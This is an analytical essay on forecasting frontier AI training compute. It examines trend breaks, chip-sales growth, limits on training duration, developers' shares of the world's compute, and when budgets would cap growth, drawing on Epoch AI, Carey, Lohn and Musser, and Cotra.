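A forecaster in 2021 could also have made the opposite mistake, by concluding that compute now doubled once every three years. That rate implied a largest run of about 10^24 FLOP by July 2025, 500 times less than Grok 4. The 2021 check correctly showed that the 3.4-month trend had ended, but three years of data containing less than one doubling were a very poor guide to the growth rate that would follow.

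### The slowdown around 2018

By 2024 there were enough models to test properly for a break. Epoch AI fitted a single exponential, and versions that allowed a break, to its top-ten models from 2010 to May 2024. It estimated the break date from the data and required at least ten models on each side. It then compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. A lower score is better, and by a common rule of thumb a difference above 10 is very strong evidence for the lower-scoring fit.

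Without the two AlphaGo systems, a line with one change of slope fit the data better than a single exponential, scoring 202 against 222 (lower is better). It also fit better in all 1,000 random resamples of the data that Epoch AI then drew. Growth slowed to 4.2× a year after a break in about January 2018, though the break could have come anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. Lohn had already found a slowdown after about 2017 in an earlier version of the same database.

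The trend changed, then, but it is less certain how. Epoch AI also fitted a version in which the trend may drop to a lower level as well as change slope. That version scored almost as well, at 203, and put growth after the break at 4.8× a year. It implies that frontier compute fell below the earlier trend once, around 2018, and then grew nearly as fast as before. Extending the 4.8× slope for ten years gives almost four times as much compute as extending 4.2×, and the fits are too close to show which is right. Allowing the slope to change also barely improved prediction. When Epoch fitted each version to nine tenths of the data and predicted the rest, the change of slope reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

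The slowdown was confined to the frontier. For notable models of all sizes, adding a break to the fit made the BIC six points worse, and fewer than half of the resamples favored a break. Epoch AI suggests an explanation that would fit this pattern. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. Most notable models were still well below that size. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, and the fits don't test it directly.

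Growth afterwards can be checked against runs that Epoch had not yet seen. In May 2024 the largest known run was Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, at 5×10^25 FLOP. Growth of 4.2× a year from there gives 4.8×10^26 by July 2025, almost exactly Epoch's later estimate for Grok 4. Unlike the match to GPT-4, this is a real forecast, but it was easy to get right. Growth of 5.3× a year would have given 7×10^26 over the same 19 months, and the estimate for Grok 4 could be off by more than that difference. The result is good evidence that fast growth continued into 2025, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the rate was 4.2× or 5.3×.

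Epoch AI's headline growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 also depends on a break. Epoch found that training compute for the ten largest language models grew about 10× a year when fitted with one line, but 5.0× a year after a break in mid-2020, when their catch-up ended. This test makes 2020 a reasonable starting point. But this kind of analysis requires ten models on each side of a break, so it would not detect a slowdown that began within the last ten frontier models.

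### Chip sales: 3.3× or 2.5×

In the second case, Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the computing capacity available from AI chips had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. On 29 October 2026 it reported that capacity had grown roughly 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year since 2024. The 2.5× rate is below the January interval.

The two growth rates can be compared to look for a slowdown because they measure the same quantity and differ mainly in the years they cover. Epoch AI fitted its January trend to the computing power sold each quarter, although the headline seems to describe the total stock of chips. The October analysis also used quarterly sales. Stock and sales can grow at different rates. In Epoch's January data, cumulative sales grew 3.3× in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, while quarterly sales grew 2.9×. That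 total is consistent with the "exceeds 15 million" in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Both rates use H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Coverage has changed slightly, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* now includes the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, which the January table did not.

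In January, Epoch published its estimates for each chip and quarter, so anyone can add them up. The table shows sales in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Quarter | All chipmakers covered | Nvidia alone | Nvidia's growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | 71 | – |
| Q4 2022 | 91 | 77 | – |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 212 | 3.0× |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 450 | 5.8× |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | 682 | 3.2× |
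| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | 1,238 | 2.8× |
| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | 1,897 | 2.8× |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | 2,373 | 2.9× |

Total sales grew 5.9× from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023. A line fitted to the seven quarters from the start of 2024 gives 2.7× a year. A single line fitted to all the complete quarters gives 3.9×, which matches neither period's growth rate. Epoch's figure of 3.3× seems to include incomplete quarters at both ends, since including them lowers the result to 3.4×. The last quarter covers less than a month of Nvidia's sales, and this missing data pulls down the end of the line, which is partly why the published rate was closer to current growth.

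The data also contain an artificial jump in the first quarter of 2024, when Amazon, AMD and Huawei are first included. Adding them raised that quarter's sales from 693,000 to 925,000 H100-equivalents and made growth across the start of 2024 look faster than it was. Epoch AI judges the effect on the growth rate to be minimal because the three companies accounted for less than 10% of production by then. That is right for cumulative sales, where their share was about 9%, but the line is fitted to quarterly sales, and they made up 25% of that quarter's total.

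Nvidia's figures avoid this problem because they cover the whole period, which makes them useful for a Chow test. With a break at the start of 2024, the fitted growth rate is 3.9× a year before the break and 2.7× after it, compared with 3.3× for a single line. The F statistic is 1.3, far below the 4.1 needed to reject a single trend. The slowdown looks sharper, from nearly 6× to under 3×, when the comparison starts at the end of 2022, because Nvidia's sales had barely grown that year. Including 2022 lowers the average growth rate before the break.

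The test assumes equal scatter throughout, but the quarters before 2024 lie much further from their line than the later ones, which makes the result less reliable. Still, the evidence that chip sales now grow about 2.5× a year is stronger than the evidence that this is a lasting departure from an older, faster trend. A forecaster mostly needs to know the current rate. The quarters since 2024 are the newest data and lie close to a straight line, so 2.5× is the better rate to start from, however one interprets 2023.

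After ten years, quarterly sales of computing power would be 16 times as large with growth of 3.3× a year as with growth of 2.5×. If the largest training run grew at the same rate as chip sales from Grok 4 onwards, it would reach 8×10^31 FLOP in 2035 with 3.3× growth and 5×10^30 FLOP with 2.5× growth.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI mentions some evidence of this, but cautions that it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. As in the invented series, the lack of significance is only weak evidence against a slowdown. With ten quarters of data and the same scatter as in 2024 and 2025, a drop from about 2.9× a year in the first half to about 2.2× in the second could fail to reach significance at the 5% level. The test is probably even less sensitive than that, because Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters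 by assuming constant sales within each period. This blurs sudden changes and makes neighboring quarters less independent than they look.

### A break or a gap between generations

Sales of computing power grow unevenly as one generation of chips replaces another. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.2 million AI chips, about as many as in the previous quarter, but the computing power it sold rose by 37%. The increase came from its new Blackwell generation, whose B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025. In the next quarter, it made up nearly 70% of chip revenue. Late in a generation, growth has to come from selling more chips of the same kind, and customers may hold back orders while they wait for the new one. Epoch AI notes that sales have sometimes shrunk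 when a new generation arrives.

The 2022 lull came at least partly from the transition between two Nvidia chips. The A100 was near the end of its run, and the H100 only began shipping late that year. From the second quarter to the fourth, total sales grew at an annualized rate of only 1.6×. An analyst who took that rate as the new trend would have failed to predict the surge that began a few months later.

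In late 2026 the industry was at a similar point. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. Shipments from Broadcom, the chip designer that supplies Google's TPUs, offer an early sign of a new generation's effect. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of these shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. One quarter from one supplier is too little evidence to overturn the 2.5× rate, but it is some evidence that the latest slowdown is not permanent.

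Comparing successive chip generations at the same stage is most useful because it removes most of the effect of the product cycle. Blackwell took over most of Nvidia's chip sales in early 2025, when all the chipmakers covered sold a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. If Rubin reaches that stage in early 2027, total sales should be near 17 million a quarter with 2.5× annual growth and near 30 million with 3.3×. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, so moderate errors in Epoch's estimates could hide the difference. Data from one more generation would help.

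After a gap, the series returns to its old trend line, whereas after a break it stays below the line and falls further behind. The largest AI data centers may provide an example. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, in steps ranging from a few percent to a doubling. Under the plans Epoch had listed by mid-2026, the record would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, stay there for 15 months, then jump to 3.5 million in late 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. The old trend would have reached about 6.5 million by that January, so on those plans alone growth would have slowed, even though the jump looks like the end of a gap. Developers could still announce or expand sites in time to close the difference, so the shortfall doesn't yet show that the trend has broken.

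Whether a flat stretch in the training compute record is a break or only a gap depends on the trend it is measured against. The record barely moved in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. That was a break from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, because compute never came near that line again, but against growth of 4× to 5× a year it was closer to a gap, caused by one exceptional run that arrived early. In September 2026 Grok 4's record was 14 months old, the same as the time between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Fourteen months without a new record would be weak evidence of a break even if developers still published their compute.

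## Separating growth that can continue from growth that cannot

A slowdown can show up in one part of a trend before the total. The growth factors of the parts multiply to give the growth factor of the total, so a part that stops growing contributes a factor of 1 from then on. If a part has a ceiling, a forecaster can estimate when it will stop growing, even while the total is still growing steadily.

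A developer takes the chips for a training run out of its own fleet, and its fleet is part of the world's supply:

computing power of a run = world's AI computing power × developer's share of it × run's share of the developer's fleet

Multiplying this by utilization and duration gives training compute. The world's computing power has no fixed ceiling, although limits on money, factories and electricity can slow its growth. The two shares and utilization can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI found that utilization rose only about 1.1× a year across the 22 models with estimates, and from a typical 30 to 50% it could at most double or triple. Duration has no arithmetic limit, but at some point a longer run stops being worth it.

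### Why longer runs stop paying

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training runs lengthened by 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). If that continued, a 100-day run in 2025 would become an eight-year run in 2035.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why no sensible developer would do this. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early gives the run more time but commits the developer to today's chips and methods. Starting late gives it better chips and methods but less time to use them. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

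result by the deadline ∝ e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date)

Setting the derivative with respect to the start date to zero gives an optimal run length of 1/g, so the best run is shorter when the field improves faster.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI later updated the calculation, using 1.35× a year for the price-performance of hardware and 3× a year for algorithmic progress, which lets a developer get the same result from fewer operations:

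g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is this wide mainly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year. The table gives results from the same formula for other run lengths.

| Length of run | Result by the deadline, compared with an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 94% |
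| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Lengthening a training run beyond nine months doesn't help, but the loss is small at first. A developer that trains for a year loses only 6%.

Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the limit on how long a training run should last. If hardware improved but algorithms did not, the best length would be more than three years. If algorithms improved by 1.5× a year instead of 3×, it would be about 17 months. A slowdown in algorithmic progress would therefore make longer runs worthwhile.

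Other assumptions matter less than one might expect. Growing budgets also give developers a reason to wait, and including them in the 2022 calculation cut the best length for a training run to 6.5 months. But a developer that can add new chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with growing budgets, improving algorithms and hardware swapping, and got 10.2 months. The model's larger gap is that it leaves out renting. A developer that rents a small fraction of the available chips does best by waiting, then training briefly on many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, though their largest runs may need too many chips for this strategy to work.

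On Epoch AI's numbers, the trend in training duration reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. OpenAI's runs may have lengthened more slowly than the trend. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5, which came out almost two years later. Growth of 1.4× a year would have given about 185 days. Two models are too few to overturn a trend fitted to 38, but competition over release dates could easily stop runs from lengthening before they reach nine months.

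Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5× a year to about 3.6× (5 ÷ 1.4), unless something else speeds up to compensate. If runs stop lengthening in May 2027, the largest run in 2035 would use about 3×10^32 FLOP, a sixteenth of what it would use if 5× growth continued.

### A fifth of the growth or a third

Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Its growth rates since 2020 imply less. The contribution of a part to exponential growth is its share of the logarithm, and with the total of 4.8× a year that Epoch reported in 2025, duration contributed

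log 1.4 ÷ log 4.8 = 0.146 ÷ 0.681 ≈ 21%

The figure of a third comes from a different fit. Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each date, started in 2018, and found growth of 1.53× a year in duration, 1.69× in the number of chips and 1.41× in the speed of each chip. It then divided the logarithm for duration by the sum of all three:

log 1.53 ÷ (log 1.53 + log 1.69 + log 1.41) = 0.185 ÷ 0.562 ≈ 33%

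About half of the gap between 21% and 33% comes from the faster growth in duration, which alone would raise the share to 27%. Slower growth in total compute, 4.17× a year in this sample, raises it further, to 30%. The rest comes from missing data. Developers disclosed different details for different models, so the growth rates of the three parts multiply to 3.6× a year instead of the measured 4.17×. Dividing by this smaller total makes every share too large.

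Each figure is reasonable for its own sample. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* applies the one-third share to the 4.8× annual growth since 2020, where a fifth fits better. With run length fixed, 5× annual growth would fall to 2.9× if longer runs had supplied a third of it, and to 3.6× if they had supplied a fifth. After ten years, the lower rate gives about seven times less compute.

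In the same analysis, Epoch AI made a more direct estimate by calculating how much compute each of 19 models would have used if its hardware had run for exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year, which implies that longer training runs contributed about a quarter of the total growth. The 90% interval, 2.3× to 4.3×, is too wide to rule out 3.6×, but that figure looks slightly optimistic.

### Training, experiments and customers

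Developers also use their chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models). A developer could make its largest training run grow faster than its total stock of chips by taking chips from these uses, but only for a while.

A final training run could grow by taking chips from a company's other work. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on inference. Final training runs cost roughly $500 million, or 7% of the total. These numbers are rough because they rely on press reports about investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Most of the $500 million is for GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives nearly $400 million.

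Two smaller Chinese developers had similar proportions. Denain and Wu estimate from the companies' stock market filings that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% if MiniMax's video models are excluded. The evidence that companies following the leaders need fewer experiments is weak. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

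If OpenAI raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 7% to 50%, and put all of that into a single run, that run could be about seven times larger than all its final runs in 2024 combined. That equals only 14 months of growth at 5× a year, and the gain could happen only once.

OpenAI shifted compute from research toward customers in 2025. Research and development took half of its compute that year, Epoch AI estimates, down from nearly three quarters of compute spending in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute quadrupled over the year, so its research compute still grew perhaps 2.7×.

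Anthropic moved the other way, according to its IPO filing. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), some of which the outlet estimated from the filing.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
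| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from about 52% to 66%, and raising it to 100% would add only another factor of 1.5. Internal use includes Anthropic staff running Claude, so the money available for training may have grown more slowly than 4.9×. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute.

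Demand from customers may limit how much compute developers can shift to training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of total AI computing power, could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The analysis modeled both reading the prompt, which is limited mostly by a chip's arithmetic speed, and writing the answer, which is limited mostly by its memory speed, and calibrated the estimates against 111 real tests. It estimated 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long sessions with AI agents. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

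The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Epoch AI estimated that supply grows 3.4× a year for a model of fixed size and demand grows about 10×. At those rates, demand that started at a fifth of supply would catch up in 18 months. But the demand figure comes from token counts at Google and across the industry, which don't show how large the models were, and better methods keep letting smaller models do the same work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) later reported that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6× in a year, faster than the 3.4× estimate but less than half of 10×.

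Other evidence points to a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), customer demand forced it to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

A chip shortage makes it more expensive for developers to use chips for training instead of serving paying customers, but it also brings in revenue they can spend on more chips. In 2025, inference took a larger share of OpenAI's chips, while at Anthropic, research took a larger share as revenue grew. Forecasters have no good reason to assume that training's share will keep rising.

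### The reinforcement-learning catch-up

Reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could scale it up much faster than they added chips, but in May 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this would soon end. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, which came out four months earlier, a pace that would multiply compute by 1,000 in a year.

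How long such growth could last depended on the starting point, the amount of compute used for o1's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't published. Epoch AI used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1, since the two scored similarly on benchmarks. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6×10^23 FLOP, around 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Reinforcement learning took only about 10^23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both had first learned from examples written by existing reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how much compute it took to build o1.

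The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 170 times R1's figure. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about a year, even allowing for growth in the largest runs. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI then estimated was growing about 4× a year. Developers seem to have agreed, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up the pace for more than one or two years.

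The pace must have slowed since, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly when. Tenfold growth every four months from R1 in January 2025 would have reached 6×10^28 FLOP by September 2026. That is 13 times what OpenAI could have done in 100 days with half of its end-of-2025 fleet, and more than three times what it could do if the fleet quadrupled again in 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and says reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Developers may therefore have kept getting better results after their compute growth slowed.

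A catch-up from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% is a hundredfold increase, but it only doubles total training compute. Extending the hundredfold growth would therefore produce a badly wrong forecast. A forecaster who looked only at the total could still miss that part of its recent growth came from a change that can't repeat.

### How much of the world's compute the laboratories use

The remaining share is the developer's share of the world's AI compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI reported that the computing power used for the largest runs was growing 2.4× a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3× a year. On those figures, the largest runs' share of the world's compute was barely increasing.

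But 2.4× growth in hardware and 1.4× growth in duration multiply to only 3.4×, far from the 4.8× growth in the same analysis. The 2.4× matches the product of chip numbers and chip speed in the fit from 2018, so it probably has the same missing-data problem. Epoch's direct estimate of 3.2× for runs of fixed length is a better guide. It implies that the largest runs' share of the world's compute grew by about 1.4× a year. A rough split of recent growth is then

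5× ≈ 1.4 (duration) × 1.4 (share of the world's compute) × 2.5 (world's compute)

Only the last of these parts has no built-in ceiling.

The laboratories had room to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five largest developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if new chips take one quarter to enter service and 51% if they take two.

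To show how fast this room could disappear, Epoch AI supposed that the top two laboratories have 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, but chip sales have since been growing 2.5× a year. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million of them in the last quarter. At those levels, sales growth of 2.5× a year means the stock also grows about 2.5× a year. The table compares the two cases.

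| Years from start | Top two's share, world grows 3× | Top two's share, world grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible (131%) |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

At 3× growth, the two laboratories reach 80% in just under five years. At 2.5×, they reach it in three years, and they would need every AI chip in the world after about three years and five months, which is spring 2029 counting from the end of 2025.

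The laboratories won't get that far, because other companies need chips for uses such as recommendation systems and open models, and long-term contracts tie up a lot of cloud capacity. But the laboratories were still gaining share in 2026. Epoch AI found that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, and each dollar also buys more computing power every year. Some of the gain came from rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which increased Anthropic's share without adding to the world's supply of chips.

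OpenAI's plans show a slight slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the company expected its data center capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, compared with 3× before. More efficient chips would make OpenAI's computing power grow faster than that, so it could still outgrow the world's.

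### When the shares stop rising

Once the laboratories' share of the world's compute levels off, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing 4× a year, the world's compute would have to grow 4× a year too. With price-performance improving by 1.49× a year, spending on chips would have to rise about 2.7× a year. Capital expenditure is already so large that Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

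Epoch AI does not predict that growth will stop. If spending stopped rising, developers could still train new models on their existing chips, and their stock of computing power would keep growing. Suppose the stock has been growing 2.5× a year and yearly spending then freezes. If price-performance keeps improving at 1.49× a year and nobody retires old chips, the stock still grows 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, before settling towards 1.5×. That would be much slower than 5× a year, but still faster than the growth in training compute before 2010.

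The largest run can also grow faster than the world's compute for some years by taking a larger share of it and training for longer. Grok 4's run took a little over 100 days on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about 1.4% of the roughly 7 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. If by 2035 one developer has half of the world's compute and uses half of its fleet for a single 8.6-month run, the run's share of the world's compute will have risen 17-fold and its duration 2.6-fold, which together multiply its compute by about 44. With the world's compute growing 2.5× a year, the largest run in 2035 would then be about 2×10^32 FLOP. The extra factor of 44 could sustain 5× annual growth until about the end of 2030.

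Those assumptions are generous. If the developer had a fifth of the world's compute and used a quarter of it for the run, the combined gain would be about 9×. Growth of 5× a year could then last only until the autumn of 2028, and the largest run in 2035 would be about 4×10^31 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the straight extrapolation. Even that requires the world's compute to keep growing 2.5× a year for the whole decade.

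## Finding when the trend costs too much

The world's AI computing power has no built-in ceiling, but somebody has to pay for it. Money was also the first limit on compute growth that forecasters tried to date. Their method needs three inputs: the cost of the largest run now, the rate at which that cost rises, and the largest budget anyone could conceivably give a single run. Cost rises more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computing every year:

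growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

years left = log(largest budget ÷ cost now) ÷ log(growth in cost)

The budget is the hardest input to estimate, but errors in it have a limited effect because how long the trend can last depends only on the budget's logarithm. If costs grow 3.5× a year, a budget ten times larger extends the trend by just 1.8 years.

### Carey's bound

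Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made this calculation two months after OpenAI published its trend. He roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind trained the system on hardware worth up to $35 million, which it also used for other projects.

Compute was growing tenfold about every 0.97 years, and the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He based the budget on the richest possible buyer, which he took to be the US government. It had spent about 1% of GDP in a year on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during Apollo. In 2018, 1% of GDP was $200 billion.

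log($200 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4.3 orders of magnitude

4.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.9 years

4.3 × 1.39 ≈ 6.0 years

The government could therefore have kept up with the trend for five or six years. A private company with a limit of $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, would have dropped out after 3.7 to 4.6 years. New chips that made computing a further 1,000 times cheaper would have added three or four years. Carey based his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years on these cases.

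He made a small arithmetic error. He should have subtracted the price trend from the compute trend of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, but a footnote shows that he subtracted it from 0.97, the number of years per order of magnitude. The two numbers are nearly equal, so the correct answer for the government, 4.5 to 5.5 years, is close to his.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a US House committee that proven hardware would be enough to sustain the trend: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey called this a bold prediction because he estimated that private companies would run out of money before then. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years is a 145,000-fold increase. GPT-4, released a few months before the five years ended, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

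Carey's bound held, but it did not help to date the end of the trend, which broke almost immediately, before anyone had run out of money. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and about a four-thousandth of his private limit. Carey wrote that his figures were upper bounds and that growth could stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. An affordability limit gives only the latest date at which a trend can end, so the middle of his range was not an estimate of the likely end date.

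### Lohn and Musser's date, and Cotra's path

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They priced computing at Google's cloud rate for its TPU v3 chip, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and assumed that the chips always ran at peak speed. They made both choices to keep the estimates low and avoid exaggerating the problem. Under these assumptions, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million, though Lohn and Musser considered $4.6 million more accurate.

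Lohn and Musser then projected the 3.4-month doubling forward. By the end of 2021, the largest run would cost over $450 million. Its cost would pass that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Improvements in price-performance would delay the GDP date only to November 2026 if it doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't broken already.

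The CSET report describes the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by the report's own figures, that model used less than a fifth of the compute on the trend line. The report also notes that Nvidia's published plan for a trillion-parameter model, at 42,000 petaflop/s-days, would have been a year behind the line.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed for advanced AI. She forecast how much developers would be willing to spend on one training run, rather than extending the compute trend. Her forecast starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. With economic growth of 3% a year, spending reaches the cap in the early 2040s.

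The table compares these paths with estimated costs. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, calculated what the 2018 trend would cost if it continued, in order to show that it couldn't, so the costs in their columns are not predictions.

| Date | 2018 trend, Carey's inputs | 2018 trend, Lohn and Musser | Cotra's path | Estimated actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $220–460 million | $9.4 million | – | $4.6 million (GPT-3) |
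| March 2023 | $23–140 billion | $9 billion | – | about $50 million (GPT-4) |
| July 2025 | $1–16 trillion | $3 trillion | $1 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) |

The columns for Carey and for Lohn and Musser differ mainly because Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which was an outlier. No training run cost as much as Lohn and Musser's figure for the end of 2021 until Grok 4, three and a half years later.

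Cotra came within a factor of about two, or 2.5 after inflation, though in 2022 she had become slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025. Her forecast was also more accurate than that of a group of skilled forecasters. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament whose questions overlapped with several of her inputs. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier contests, expected the most expensive run by 2024 to use $35 million of compute, but GPT-4 had already cost more than that. One accurate forecast doesn't validate Cotra's whole path, and its later growth of 1.4× a year is much slower than anything in the record so far.

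Lohn and Musser were right that growth of more than 11× a year had to stop, but it did not follow, as they concluded, that AI progress would have to rely less on compute. Growth could slow to 4× or 5× a year and still be very fast, and the compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

### The calculation from Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is the best available starting cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. In July 2026 that cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. As with compute, the database may be missing newer runs.

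The growth rate is less settled. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year, but its earlier study found 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×). The costs of GPT-3 and Grok 4 imply about 2.5× a year, so the table uses both rates. Its first two budgets are Epoch AI's figures for the peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, scaled to today's economy (0.4% and 0.8% of US GDP). The last budget is roughly gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

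| Largest budget for one run | Date reached at 3.5× a year | Date reached at 2.4× a year | Run that this budget would buy in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project) | late 2029 | autumn 2031 | 7×10^30 |
| $244 billion (Apollo) | mid-2030 | summer 2032 | 1.3×10^31 |
| $1 trillion | summer 2031 | early 2034 | 5×10^31 |
| $110 trillion (gross world product) | spring 2035 | 2039 | 6×10^33 |

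The last column assumes that price-performance keeps improving by 1.49× a year. At that rate, it would rise from Grok 4's 10^18 FLOP per dollar to about 5.5×10^19 in ten years.

If costs grow 3.5× a year until mid-2035, the largest run will cost about $135 trillion, roughly what the world would produce that year with ordinary economic growth. Ten more years of 5× annual growth in compute would therefore be unaffordable in anything like today's economy, under any reasonable estimate of the starting cost. If costs grew 2.4× a year instead, the 2035 run would use about 1.7×10^32 FLOP and cost about $3 trillion, which is also hard to imagine.

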